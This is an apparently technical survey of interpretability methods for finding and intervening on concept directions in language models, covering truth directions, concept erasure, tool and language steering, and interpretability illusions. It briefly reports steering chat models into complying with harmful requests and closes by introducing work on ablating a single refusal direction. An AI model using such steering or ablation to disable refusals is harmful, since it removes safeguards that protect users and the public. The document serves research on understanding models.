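The second coordinate can't separate the classes by itself, since its average is zero in both, but it helps to interpret the first. Take the activation (0.5, 1.5), which the difference in means would label positive. The two coordinates tend to rise together, and a second coordinate of 1.5 normally comes with an extra 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 in the first. Subtracting that from the first coordinate leaves −0.7, which suggests a negative example.

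The best linear classifier makes this correction for every activation. Its direction is

Σ⁻¹δ = (5.56, −4.44)

or (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length one, and it is right 95% of the time. This formula is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Logistic regression instead adjusts the weights of a classifier step by step until the correct labels are as probable as possible. But Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that it arrives at the same direction, given unlimited data and two normal classes with the same covariance.

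Other methods don't use labels. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, which may be unrelated to the concept. In the example, it gives (0.87, 0.48) because the scatter within the classes tilts the direction towards the diagonal.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses pairs of statements in which one must be true and the other false. It trains a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, so that the two probabilities add up to about one and aren't both near one half. The method uses no labels, so it doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". Any other property that differs within every pair could also satisfy these conditions.

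| Method | Direction | Correct labels | Change in second coordinate when steering raises the first by 2 | Gap between class means after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| Linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression | (0.78, −0.62) | 95% | −1.6 | 1.25 |
| Principal component analysis | (0.87, 0.48) | 75% | +1.1 | 0.97 |

The most accurate classifier has the worst direction for intervening on the model. The classes don't differ on average in the second coordinate, but steering along the classifier's direction changes it considerably. If that coordinate represents something unrelated, such as the length of the prompt, the model will behave as if the prompt had become shorter. Ablating the classifier's direction also fails to remove the concept, because the class means remain 1.25 apart and a newly trained linear classifier would still be right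 68% of the time. Ablating the difference in means puts both class means at (0, 0), and a new linear classifier can then do no better than guessing.

A classifier's weights combine where the classes differ with how to cancel the noise. Cancelling noise is useful for reading a concept but not for changing it.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark used this argument to criticise how researchers had looked for a "truth direction" in language models. If truth lies along one direction, and another feature varies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it, logistic regression tilts away from the other feature and misses the truth direction. They recommended the difference in means instead, which they called a mass-mean probe. They still multiply δ by Σ⁻¹ to classify statements like those in the training data, but they use δ alone as their estimate of the truth direction.

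They tested this on LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Each country appeared in false statements about as often as in true ones, so that statements ending in "China" were true no more often than others.

They ran a patching experiment to decide which activations to use. The prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and they replaced its activations one at a time with those from a prompt about Toronto. In the model with 13 billion weights, the answer depended strongly on the activations at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, which suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.

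Marks and Tegmark then computed directions from one set of statements and used them to steer the model on another. The test prompts made claims about what Spanish words mean, and the model had to label each claim true or false. A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. Each cell below gives the score for turning false into true, then for turning true into false.

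| Model and training statements | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | not applicable | 0.77 / 0.90 |
| 13 billion weights, cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| 70 billion weights, cities | 0.55 / 0.99 | not applicable | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| 70 billion weights, cities and their negations | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.95 |

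When two more training sets about the sizes of numbers are included, the difference in means had the strongest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although all three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Its advantage was very large in the smaller model and mostly slight in the larger one.

Logistic regression may have done worse partly because of how the paper scaled the vectors. It adjusted each vector's length until, according to that vector's own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. In the two-dimensional example, the best classifier's vector, scaled this way, moves the average negative activation from (−1, 0) to (0.22, −0.98). The classifier gives that point the same score as (1, 0), but the first coordinate has moved only 61% of the way from −1 to 1. Under this rule, a classifier's vector can never be longer than the difference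 in means, so logistic regression may have changed the model's activations less.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark computed a difference in means from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, since likelihood has no direct connection with truth. In the smaller model this vector still scored 0.70 and 0.54, so a vector can evidently change a model's judgements of truth without being a truth direction. It may have had this effect because correct translations are also much more probable as text, but the paper lists the result among its unanswered questions.

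### What the theorems guarantee

A 2023 post from EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives Nora Belrose's proof that the difference in means, δ, is the safest direction to add when we don't know how the model reads a concept. Suppose the model reads it with a linear function β·x + α, where β is unknown, and assume only that this function predicts our labels better than the best constant guess. Then β·δ must be positive, so adding δ raises the function's output.

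The proof is by contradiction:

- If β·δ is zero or negative, the function's average output is no higher on positive examples than on negative ones.
- For a convex loss, meaning an error measure whose graph curves upwards, replacing each output by its class average can't increase the error.
- Those averages are equal or the wrong way round, so replacing both with the overall average can't increase the error either.
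- The overall average is a constant guess, so the original function was no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

Adding a·u to an activation changes the model's reading by a·β·u. We know that β has a positive component along δ, but its perpendicular component could be anything. δ is therefore the only direction guaranteed to move the reading the right way. For any other u, some possible β would make the reading fall when we want it to rise.

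Suppose the model in the two-dimensional example reads the concept with β = (1, 2). This reading gets 64% of labels correct, which is poor but better than chance. Adding one unit of the difference in means raises the reading by 1, while adding one unit of the best classifier's direction lowers it by 0.47.

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change, since β·δ can be positive but tiny. It also applies to every linear function that predicts the labels better than a constant guess, including functions that track some other property correlated with the labels. Steering with δ raises the outputs of those functions too, so the theorem gives good protection against missing the concept but none against changing other properties.

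On removing a concept, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Replacing every activation with its class average can't increase a linear predictor's error, and if those averages are equal, it makes the predictor's output constant. If the averages differ, tilting a constant predictor slightly towards δ reduces the standard loss for training classifiers, so the constant was not optimal.

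The theorem explains the last column of the table above. With two classes, a projection that removes a single direction can prevent every linear classifier from detecting the concept only if that direction is δ. Directional ablation removes δ, but it changes the activations more than necessary.

In the example, ablation replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0, x₂). *LEACE* introduces a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, which replaces it with (0.8x₂, x₂). The first coordinate becomes the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. Since x₂ has the same average in both classes, so does the guess, which therefore carries no linear information about the concept. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for ablation.

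If someone knows the correct label of every activation, an even smaller edit is enough. A follow-up post from EleutherAI shows that for two equally large classes, the best edit adds δ/2 to every negative example and subtracts δ/2 from every positive one. In the example, this reduces the average squared change to 1. But the edit depends on the label and can leave non-linear traces of it. In preliminary experiments, networks trained on the edited activations often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the originals.

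Even when two classes have equal averages, a non-linear function may be able to separate them. If half the positive examples are at (2, 0), half are at (−2, 0) and all the negative examples are at (0, 0), both averages are (0, 0) and no linear classifier can fully separate the classes, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. Later layers might therefore use a concept that no linear probe can find.

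### Prompts that differ in more than one way

A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of prompts. Suppose that the concept adds a vector c to the activation and formal wording adds a vector f, while b is what all the prompts have in common. If 90% of the positive prompts and 10% of the negative ones are formal, the averages are

positive: b + c + 0.9f

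negative: b + 0.1f

and their difference is c + 0.8f. Collecting more prompts of the same kind won't help, because the 0.8 comes from the design of the contrast set and not from sampling error. If c and f are perpendicular and equally long, the result has a cosine of 0.78 with the concept and 0.62 with formality.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in models that process images. In a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without one. If the two properties add up as in the example, a difference in means for "chest tube" includes 0.77 times the vector for "collapsed lung". The properties occur together because doctors put in chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, not because the contrast was badly designed.

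Removing a mixed vector can damage the representation of the other property and leave some of the concept behind. With c = (1, 0) and f = (0, 1), ablating the direction of (1, 0.8) damages the representation of formality. The overall class means become equal, as the theorem in *LEACE* requires, but among formal prompts alone the positive and negative averages are still 0.62 apart, compared with 1 before. He et al. prove that when the two properties are associated, any edit that equalises the overall class means and preserves any linear signal for the other property must leave a linear trace of the concept within at least one group. Their solution is to compute the differences separately for images with and without a collapsed lung and remove both, which requires labels for the other property as well.

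*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much topic imbalance in the contrast set harms steering. For ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, it built some training sets with a natural mix of topics and others with about 90% of the examples from one topic. A method that subtracts a grand mean, closely related to the difference in means, scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed one. The vector from the skewed sets had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so it was mostly a topic vector. Removing that direction using true topic labels raised the score to 0.583. The paper's own method, which doesn't need topic labels, reached 0.543.

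A remedy that takes less effort is to add prompts that reverse the link between the unwanted property and the one being sought. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent how closely two words are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. These words appear together in "The city of Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. Training on both kinds of statement should largely cancel out the effect of the association, and steering did improve when they added negations to the statements about cities. But when they added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements, the score for making the smaller model treat false statements as true fell from 0.71 to 0.26, which they call surprising and don't explain.

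A vector can separate the contrast set well and still be mixed. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a chat model with about two billion weights, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The difference in means separated the two groups perfectly. Adding this vector should have made the model say more often that it didn't know, but the model refused less often and made up more answers. They conclude that the vector had captured differences in the structure of the prompts.

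A second vector, built from the model's output vectors for cautious and confident opening words, also separated the two groups almost perfectly, but its cosine with the difference in means was only 0.11. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, many nearly unrelated directions can separate 100 prompts, so perfect separation is weak evidence of which direction the model uses. Belrose's theorem doesn't help, because it covers linear prediction of whether the thing is real, and the model's decision to refuse may depend on something else.

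### Classes with more than one cluster

A difference in means summarises each class by one average, which can be misleading if a class consists of several clusters. Suppose that half the positive examples are at (2, 0), half are at (0, 2) and the negative ones are at (0, 0). The difference in means is (1, 1), and adding it moves a negative activation to a point halfway between the two positive clusters, where there are no examples.

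Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, state that using the difference in means assumes both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance. Under that assumption, adding the difference turns one distribution into the other with the least possible movement. If the covariances differ, the same shift still aligns the means but does not correct the spread or the correlations.

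The paper argues that real classes have several clusters, and plots last-token activations from two chat models in which harmful requests fall into groups with related content. The plots are weak evidence, because the clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as it is told to find, even if the data contain none. The steering results are better evidence. The steering method finds clusters in each class, matches the negative clusters to nearby positive ones, and shifts each activation by a weighted mixture of the differences between matched clusters. The paper reports that this method was consistently better than a single vector at making chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights comply with harmful requests. A method with more vectors may do better for other reasons too, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one shift suits every prompt.

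### The wrong token or layer

Even a well-designed contrast set can give a misleading vector if the activations come from the wrong token. Marks and Tegmark usually took them from the full stop at the end of a statement. When they used the last word instead, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so true and false statements ending in "China" clustered together. The best position also varied between models. The two smaller LLaMA-2 models gathered information about a statement at its final punctuation, while the largest did so for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

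The concept a vector represents can depend on the layer it comes from. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. We would expect this pattern from a feature like close association. Deeper in the model the two directions became perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. Someone using only the plain statements would have found a clear "truth direction" in all of these layers, but only the later ones contained a direction that also worked for negations.

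### Too few prompts

With few prompts, the averages themselves are noisy. If each class has n prompts and the activations vary around their class average with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the error in the difference in means has a squared length of about 2dσ²/n. Two estimates from separate sets of prompts should then have a cosine of roughly

|δ|² / (|δ|² + 2dσ²/n)

where |δ| is the true distance between the class means.

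Methods that correct for covariance have a much harder problem. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B, an open chat model from Meta, has 8,192 entries. The difference in means requires 8,192 numbers, but the covariance matrix has about 33.6 million different entries. With only 50 prompts the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula for linear discriminant analysis can't be applied. Ridge regression gets around this by adding a constant λ to the diagonal, which gives a direction proportional to

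(S + λI)⁻¹δ

where S is the estimated covariance of all the activations and I is the identity matrix. With a very large λ this approaches the difference in means. With a small one it relies heavily on the noisy estimate S.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compared the two methods on this model, using 100 prompts that asked for something mildly at odds with a chat model's usual values, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question and answered the other 58, according to a majority vote of other language models. The study split the prompts in half and computed a direction from each half, using the last prompt token at layer 40 of 80.

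The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82 with each other when computed as a difference in means, but only 0.29 when computed by ridge regression. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.82 implies that the direction from each half has a cosine of about 0.91 with the one that unlimited data would give. The ridge directions were no better at separating held-out prompts. Their AUC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.96 and 0.91 on the two halves, compared with 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference in means.

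Jalal-Kamali also steered the model with the difference in means from one half of the prompts and tested the steered model on the 50 prompts in the other half. A typical activation at that layer had a length of 12.1, which gives a scale for the steering strengths.

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

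The extreme values come from adding a vector about as long as the activation itself, a very large change, but the replies remained fluent.

Ablating the direction at every layer reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the halves swapped roles. Ablating a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23. The steering experiment didn't test a random direction, so the ablation result is better controlled. The ablation also shows that the direction accounts for most, but not all, of the behaviour in these prompts.

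The study covers one behaviour in one model, and agreement between the two halves measures only sampling error. The researcher sorted these prompts by how the model had responded, so the groups may also differ in how clear the requests were. There is evidence of this, because a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had produced none of the replies, still predicted the larger model's behaviour with 72% accuracy (adjusted for the unequal group sizes). A probe on the larger model's own activations peaked at 87%. Both halves of the data share this difference in clarity, so both directions probably contain some of it, and comparing them can't show how much.

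## What does an intervention on a direction prove?

A precise estimate of a direction doesn't tell us whether the model relies on it. Someone who explains a behaviour by a direction is usually making three claims at once:

- We can read a property from the model's activations along the direction.
- Changing the activations along the direction changes the behaviour.
- The model ordinarily uses the direction to produce the behaviour.

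The direction explains the behaviour only if the model ordinarily uses it, and this is the hardest of the claims to establish.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which the three claims come apart. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and returns a weighted sum of them:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

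The network just copies its input to its output.

| Hidden value | Does it track x? | Output after adding 1 to it | Output after setting it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | x | x |
| h₂ | no, it is always 0 | x + 2 | x |
| h₃ | yes | x + 1 | 0 |

Only h₃ carries the input x to the output. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but the output doesn't depend on h₁. Changing h₂ affects the output twice as much as changing h₃, but h₂ never varies when the network runs normally.

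Steering tests whether a change along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency). In this network, h₂ passes that test even though it plays no part in normal operation. Ablation tests whether the behaviour disappears without the direction (necessity). It can miss a direction that matters if other components take over, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. It can also make a direction look important when it has no special link to the behaviour. For example, if ablation destroys a model's comprehension of a request, the model will stop refusing it.

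Passing both tests is better evidence, but still not proof. For example, the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between h₁ and h₂, passes both. A probe can read x from its projection, which is 0.71x. Adding v raises the output by 1.41. Ablating v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0. The direction is readable, sufficient and necessary, yet it has no component along h₃, the only hidden value that passes the input on to the output. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2.

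### Controls

Nobody can check a language model's wiring at a glance, so researchers use controls to rule out other reasons why an intervention might work.

The most common control is a random vector of equal length. If random vectors change the behaviour too, the effect comes from disturbing the model in general. However, a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so this control can't rule out a specific alternative. To do that, researchers have to steer with the alternative itself, as Marks and Tegmark did with their vector for likely text.

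Researchers should test an intervention at several strengths and with both signs. If a direction governs a behaviour, reversing the sign should reverse the effect. They should compare the strength with how much activations vary along the direction in normal use, because an effect that appears only at ten times that amount may involve states that the model never enters. They should also test unrelated abilities. If the steered model starts repeating itself or fails at arithmetic, the intervention may have changed the behaviour by damaging the model more generally.

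A more demanding control uses only the amount of the direction that occurs naturally. Suppose two prompts lead to different behaviour and produce activations a and b. Instead of adding an arbitrary multiple of v to b, we replace only b's projection onto v with a's:

b' = b + (v·a − v·b)v

We then compare this effect with the effect of replacing all of b with a. If the partial swap has nearly as much effect as the full one, the direction accounts for most of the relevant difference between the two runs at that point in the model.

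### Choosing a tool

Chat models can call tools, such as a calendar or a weather service, by writing the tool's name. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked for directions that determine which tool a model calls. Each prompt listed 15 tools, gave a request, and ended where the model had to write a tool's name. For each tool, they averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over two example requests. To switch the model from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and added 0.7 times the difference at the same token. They tested this on requests not used in the averages.

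In eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights, steering at the last layer made the model call the target tool in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. In the three models the study examined most closely, random vectors of equal length switched at most three pairs at any layer.

A vector at the last layer may simply raise the score of the target's first token. A clear sign of this is that no model ever switched between any of the four tools whose names began with "get". Wu and colleagues therefore compared their direction with an "output direction", built from the model's output vectors for the two names. They also renamed the tools so that no two shared a first token. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs each vector switched after the renaming. All the vectors for a given pair and layer had the same length.

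| Model and layer | Steering direction | Steering direction minus its output part | Output direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

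At the last layer, the steering direction works only because it overlaps with the output direction. In the middle layers it works almost as well without that overlap, so there it must affect something that later layers turn into a name. Wu and colleagues picked these middle layers because the contrast was largest there, which makes the result look stronger. But the steering direction also worked better than the output direction at the same layers when they held out different requests.

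They also tested the steering direction at its naturally occurring strength. They took two requests for different tools, computed the difference between the activations at the last prompt token, and patched in either the whole difference or only the part along the steering direction. Across five models, they found 29 layers at which patching in the whole difference closed at least a fifth of the logit gap between the two tools. At these layers, 46–86% of the difference's length lay along the steering direction. Patching in that part alone had 30–84% of the full effect, and patching in the rest had 17–49%. A random vector of the same length as the part along the direction changed the gap by at most 8.8%.

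At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, the whole difference closed 76% of the gap. The part along the direction closed 35% on its own, and the rest of the difference closed 20%. These separate effects sum to only 55%, so later layers don't simply add them up.

This is the best evidence in the study that models ordinarily use these directions. Wu and colleagues computed each direction from other requests, and it still captured a large share of what differed when the model chose for itself. The rest of the difference also matters, so the direction doesn't account for the whole choice. The method also has trouble with similar tools, and never switched the model between "send_email" and "send_message". On a list of real tools from several fields, it often moved the model to the right field but usually not to the right tool. A direction computed only from the average of each field succeeded and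 failed on exactly the same cases in that list.

Reading the tool from the model's activations would have been much weaker evidence than intervening on them. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well, so a successful probe might be detecting only the topic of the request.

### Choosing a language

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studies what determines the language of a reply. For each layer, Srivastav applied principal component analysis to activations from 20,000 sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages. A steering strength of 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the languages along that component.

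In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering at layer 18 with a strength of 5 made 99.4% of the characters in replies to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of equal length. Steering the opposite way lowered the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors lowered it only to 86.6%. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so the axis does more than switch scripts. In late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random vectors also changed the language of some replies, which could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the axis without this comparison.

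A strength of 5 is well outside the normal range, but smaller shifts also worked. At layer 17, a strength of 3 gave 94.9% Chinese characters, and at layer 18, a strength of 2 turned Chinese replies into English. These shifts are still two or three times the natural distance, whereas Wu and colleagues used less than the full difference between tools. The activations probably contain other information about the language, which a strong shift along one direction can override.

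The ablation results fit this explanation. When Srivastav removed the axis at a single early or middle layer, the replies to Chinese prompts stayed at 89.0% Chinese characters. Ablation made a large difference only at the last layer, where it reduced the share to 17.6% and most replies were in English. In the middle layers, the axis is therefore sufficient to change the language but not necessary for keeping it, possibly because later attention heads can recover the language from earlier tokens in the prompt.

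Srivastav concludes that the model selects a language late and defaults to English when it loses the signal. The results for tool choice suggest instead that the last-layer axis may mostly raise or lower the scores of Chinese tokens. Steering at that layer also often made the model repeat itself.

The evidence on side effects is mixed. In one example, steering turned a refusal in Spanish into the same refusal in English, which suggests that steering along the axis can change the language without changing the decision to refuse. Srivastav says the steered replies preserve meaning. But in one Spanish example, the steered reply to a sentence about diabetes research opens with a misspelt word and asks what the user's query is based on.

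### Readable properties that steering barely changes

Galeone and colleagues, whose difference in means detected questions about invented things but backfired as a steering vector, also looked at what determines the output near the end of the model. After a question about the capital of Norlandia, the most probable next token at layer 25 was "Nor", with a probability of about 99%. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the most prominent name. When they removed the activation's component along a second vector that also detected invented things, the prediction hardly changed. The signal in this case seems to be like h₁ in the small network, which a probe can read but which doesn't affect the output.

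Galeone and colleagues contrast this with the format of replies. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Gemma 2-2B-it always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. A vector built from the output vectors for an opening brace and for those marks could both detect the wrapping and remove it from every reply, while none of 100 random vectors removed it. Yet a difference in means for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to this vector. They conclude that the angle between a detecting and a steering vector doesn't predict whether steering will succeed.

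They also report that rotating their second detection vector 15° towards a refusal vector raised refusals of the subtler invented questions from 13% to 60%. However, the 13% is the refusal rate without any steering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rotation. In a preliminary test on 20 questions, the unrotated vector raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the rotated one raised them to 90%, a difference of one question. Their evidence that detection vectors fail to control refusal is therefore convincing for the difference in means, but much weaker for the second vector.

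Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the human tendency to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute a direction for "settled" versus "on paper" at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, and the direction also separated new prompts. They then steered the model on 648 casino and investment prompts, which asked for a stake of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

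The median change was zero at every strength, for both the stake and the risk level. The average stake rose by 7 francs at a strength of +50, but it also rose by 12 francs at −50, so reversing the sign didn't reverse the effect. Within the matched pairs, differences along the direction were also almost uncorrelated with differences in stakes (the correlation was 0.07).

The positive control makes this null result hard to interpret. In the control, the model had to say directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper, a question the direction should help it answer. Steering at +100 raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed close to chance. This check used a slightly different version of the direction, and some of its prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice. But if steering hardly affected answers to the direct question, the experiment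 may have had no effective way to change the property, so the lack of change in gambling is weak evidence about how the model gambles.

A failed intervention can have several causes:

- Researchers may have used the wrong layer. In Qwen 3 4B, on the original tool list, the steering direction switched only 8 of 210 pairs at layer 21 but 125 at layer 24. Walsh and Barkett's main test used one layer and one token position.
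- The property may be readable but unused for this behaviour, as the copying of names suggests for questions about invented things.
- Later layers may compensate. Galeone and colleagues found that the larger Gemma 2-9B resisted steering that had worked in the smaller model, though they don't know why.

Patching the whole activation helps distinguish between these explanations. If replacing the whole activation at one layer and token doesn't change the behaviour, replacing only its component along a direction there is unlikely to. If the full replacement changes the behaviour but replacing only the component along the direction doesn't, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on that direction.

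### How a patch can wake a silent pathway

Successful interventions can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens inside an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 values, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream.

1. The matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it discards at least 2,304 of them. Changes in those dimensions have no effect on the output.
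2. Some of the discarded directions still track the property, because the layer computes its values from a residual stream that contains it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected.
3. Other directions would change the model's answer if they were active, but have about the same value for both prompts. They call such a direction dormant.
4. Combine a disconnected direction d and a dormant direction s into v = (d + s)/√2. The two prompts have different projections onto v because they differ along d.
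5. Patching along v adds a multiple of the whole of v, including s. Later layers ignore the change along d but respond to the change along s, which neither prompt would have produced.

In the small network, h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, although h₃ is still 1.

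Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They trained directions to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction in an MLP layer that seemed to play no role in the task and another in the residual stream after that layer, and tested both on new names and sentence templates. For the residual stream, "disconnected" in the table means having no effect on the output of the query matrices of the three main Name Mover heads.

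| What they patched | MLP layer: reduction in logit gap | MLP layer: wrong name predicted | Residual stream: reduction in logit gap | Residual stream: wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. In the MLP layer, removing a component that can't affect the output by itself eliminates most of the effect. Patching the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, far higher than expected by chance.

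Makelov and colleagues found an effective MLP direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the layer can't have learned that direction. They expect such directions in any unused MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

Dormant pathways may also explain why changing the weights of one MLP layer can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, which can work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact was stored.

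### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that the effect will be common, but regard it as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations.

Their main argument applies the GPT-2 test to h₃, the hidden value that does transmit the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and removing the part of h₃'s direction that has no effect on the output leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives an output of 5 along h₃ but only 1.8 along the shorter vector, so the test would reject h₃'s direction even though it is faithful.

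The example depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to length one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the discrepancy larger, but it does the opposite. The rescaled vector is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 1 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 5, the same as for h₃. However, the illusory direction also passes the test. The small network has only one output, so the same vector remains whichever direction we start with. The test can be informative in GPT-2, where the output weights read 768 dimensions, but it doesn't define faithfulness. A direction that the model does use can extend into dimensions that later weights don't read, because activations vary there too.

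Wu, Geiger and colleagues also call the experimental evidence weak. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit measure can show a reduction of about 50% when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes almost half the logit gap is important even if it rarely changes the prediction alone. That seems right for a study of single components. But the weak result also means that the MLP direction would not have misled anyone who compared it with the one in the residual stream.

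Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more general than produce the other prompt's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new sentences for the test.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the model. In the small network, let v be the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, and let w = (0.71, −0.71, 0) be perpendicular to it. The direction v contributes x to the output, w contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. We can describe the network as computing x − x + x, where v transmits the input and w cancels it. Both descriptions give the right output for every input. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially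 since the effect also appears with random weights.

Even with this reply, a successful patch along a direction does not by itself prove that the direction explains the behaviour. If we accept the description with cancelling signals, the MLP layer as a whole still contributes almost nothing to choosing the name, so an explanation that assigns the choice to a direction in that layer is misleading. Using only the natural amount of a direction does not rule out this error, because an illusory direction passes that test too. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole activation helps guard against it. In the tool-choice study, the full patch had a large effect wherever the researchers evaluated the direction, but in GPT-2's MLP layer it had almost none.

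The illusion is less of a problem for a difference in means than for a direction trained for its effect on the output. A dormant direction has about the same value in both groups of prompts, so subtracting one average from the other largely removes it. In the small network, the difference in means is proportional to (1, 0, 1), so it has no component along h₂, but it does include the unused h₁. In a real model, adding a large multiple of a difference in means to the activations can still make later layers respond in unusual ways.

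## Is refusal governed by a single direction?

Chat models refuse some requests, usually because an answer could help someone do harm. Refusal is a convenient test case because developers train it deliberately and it is easy to recognise in a reply. Work on refusal also made explanations based on linear directions well known. Later researchers agree that one direction can control refusal in many models, but dispute that only one direction does so.

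### One direction per model

After giving up on searching for a refusal circuit, Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used another 32 of each to choose among the resulting vectors.

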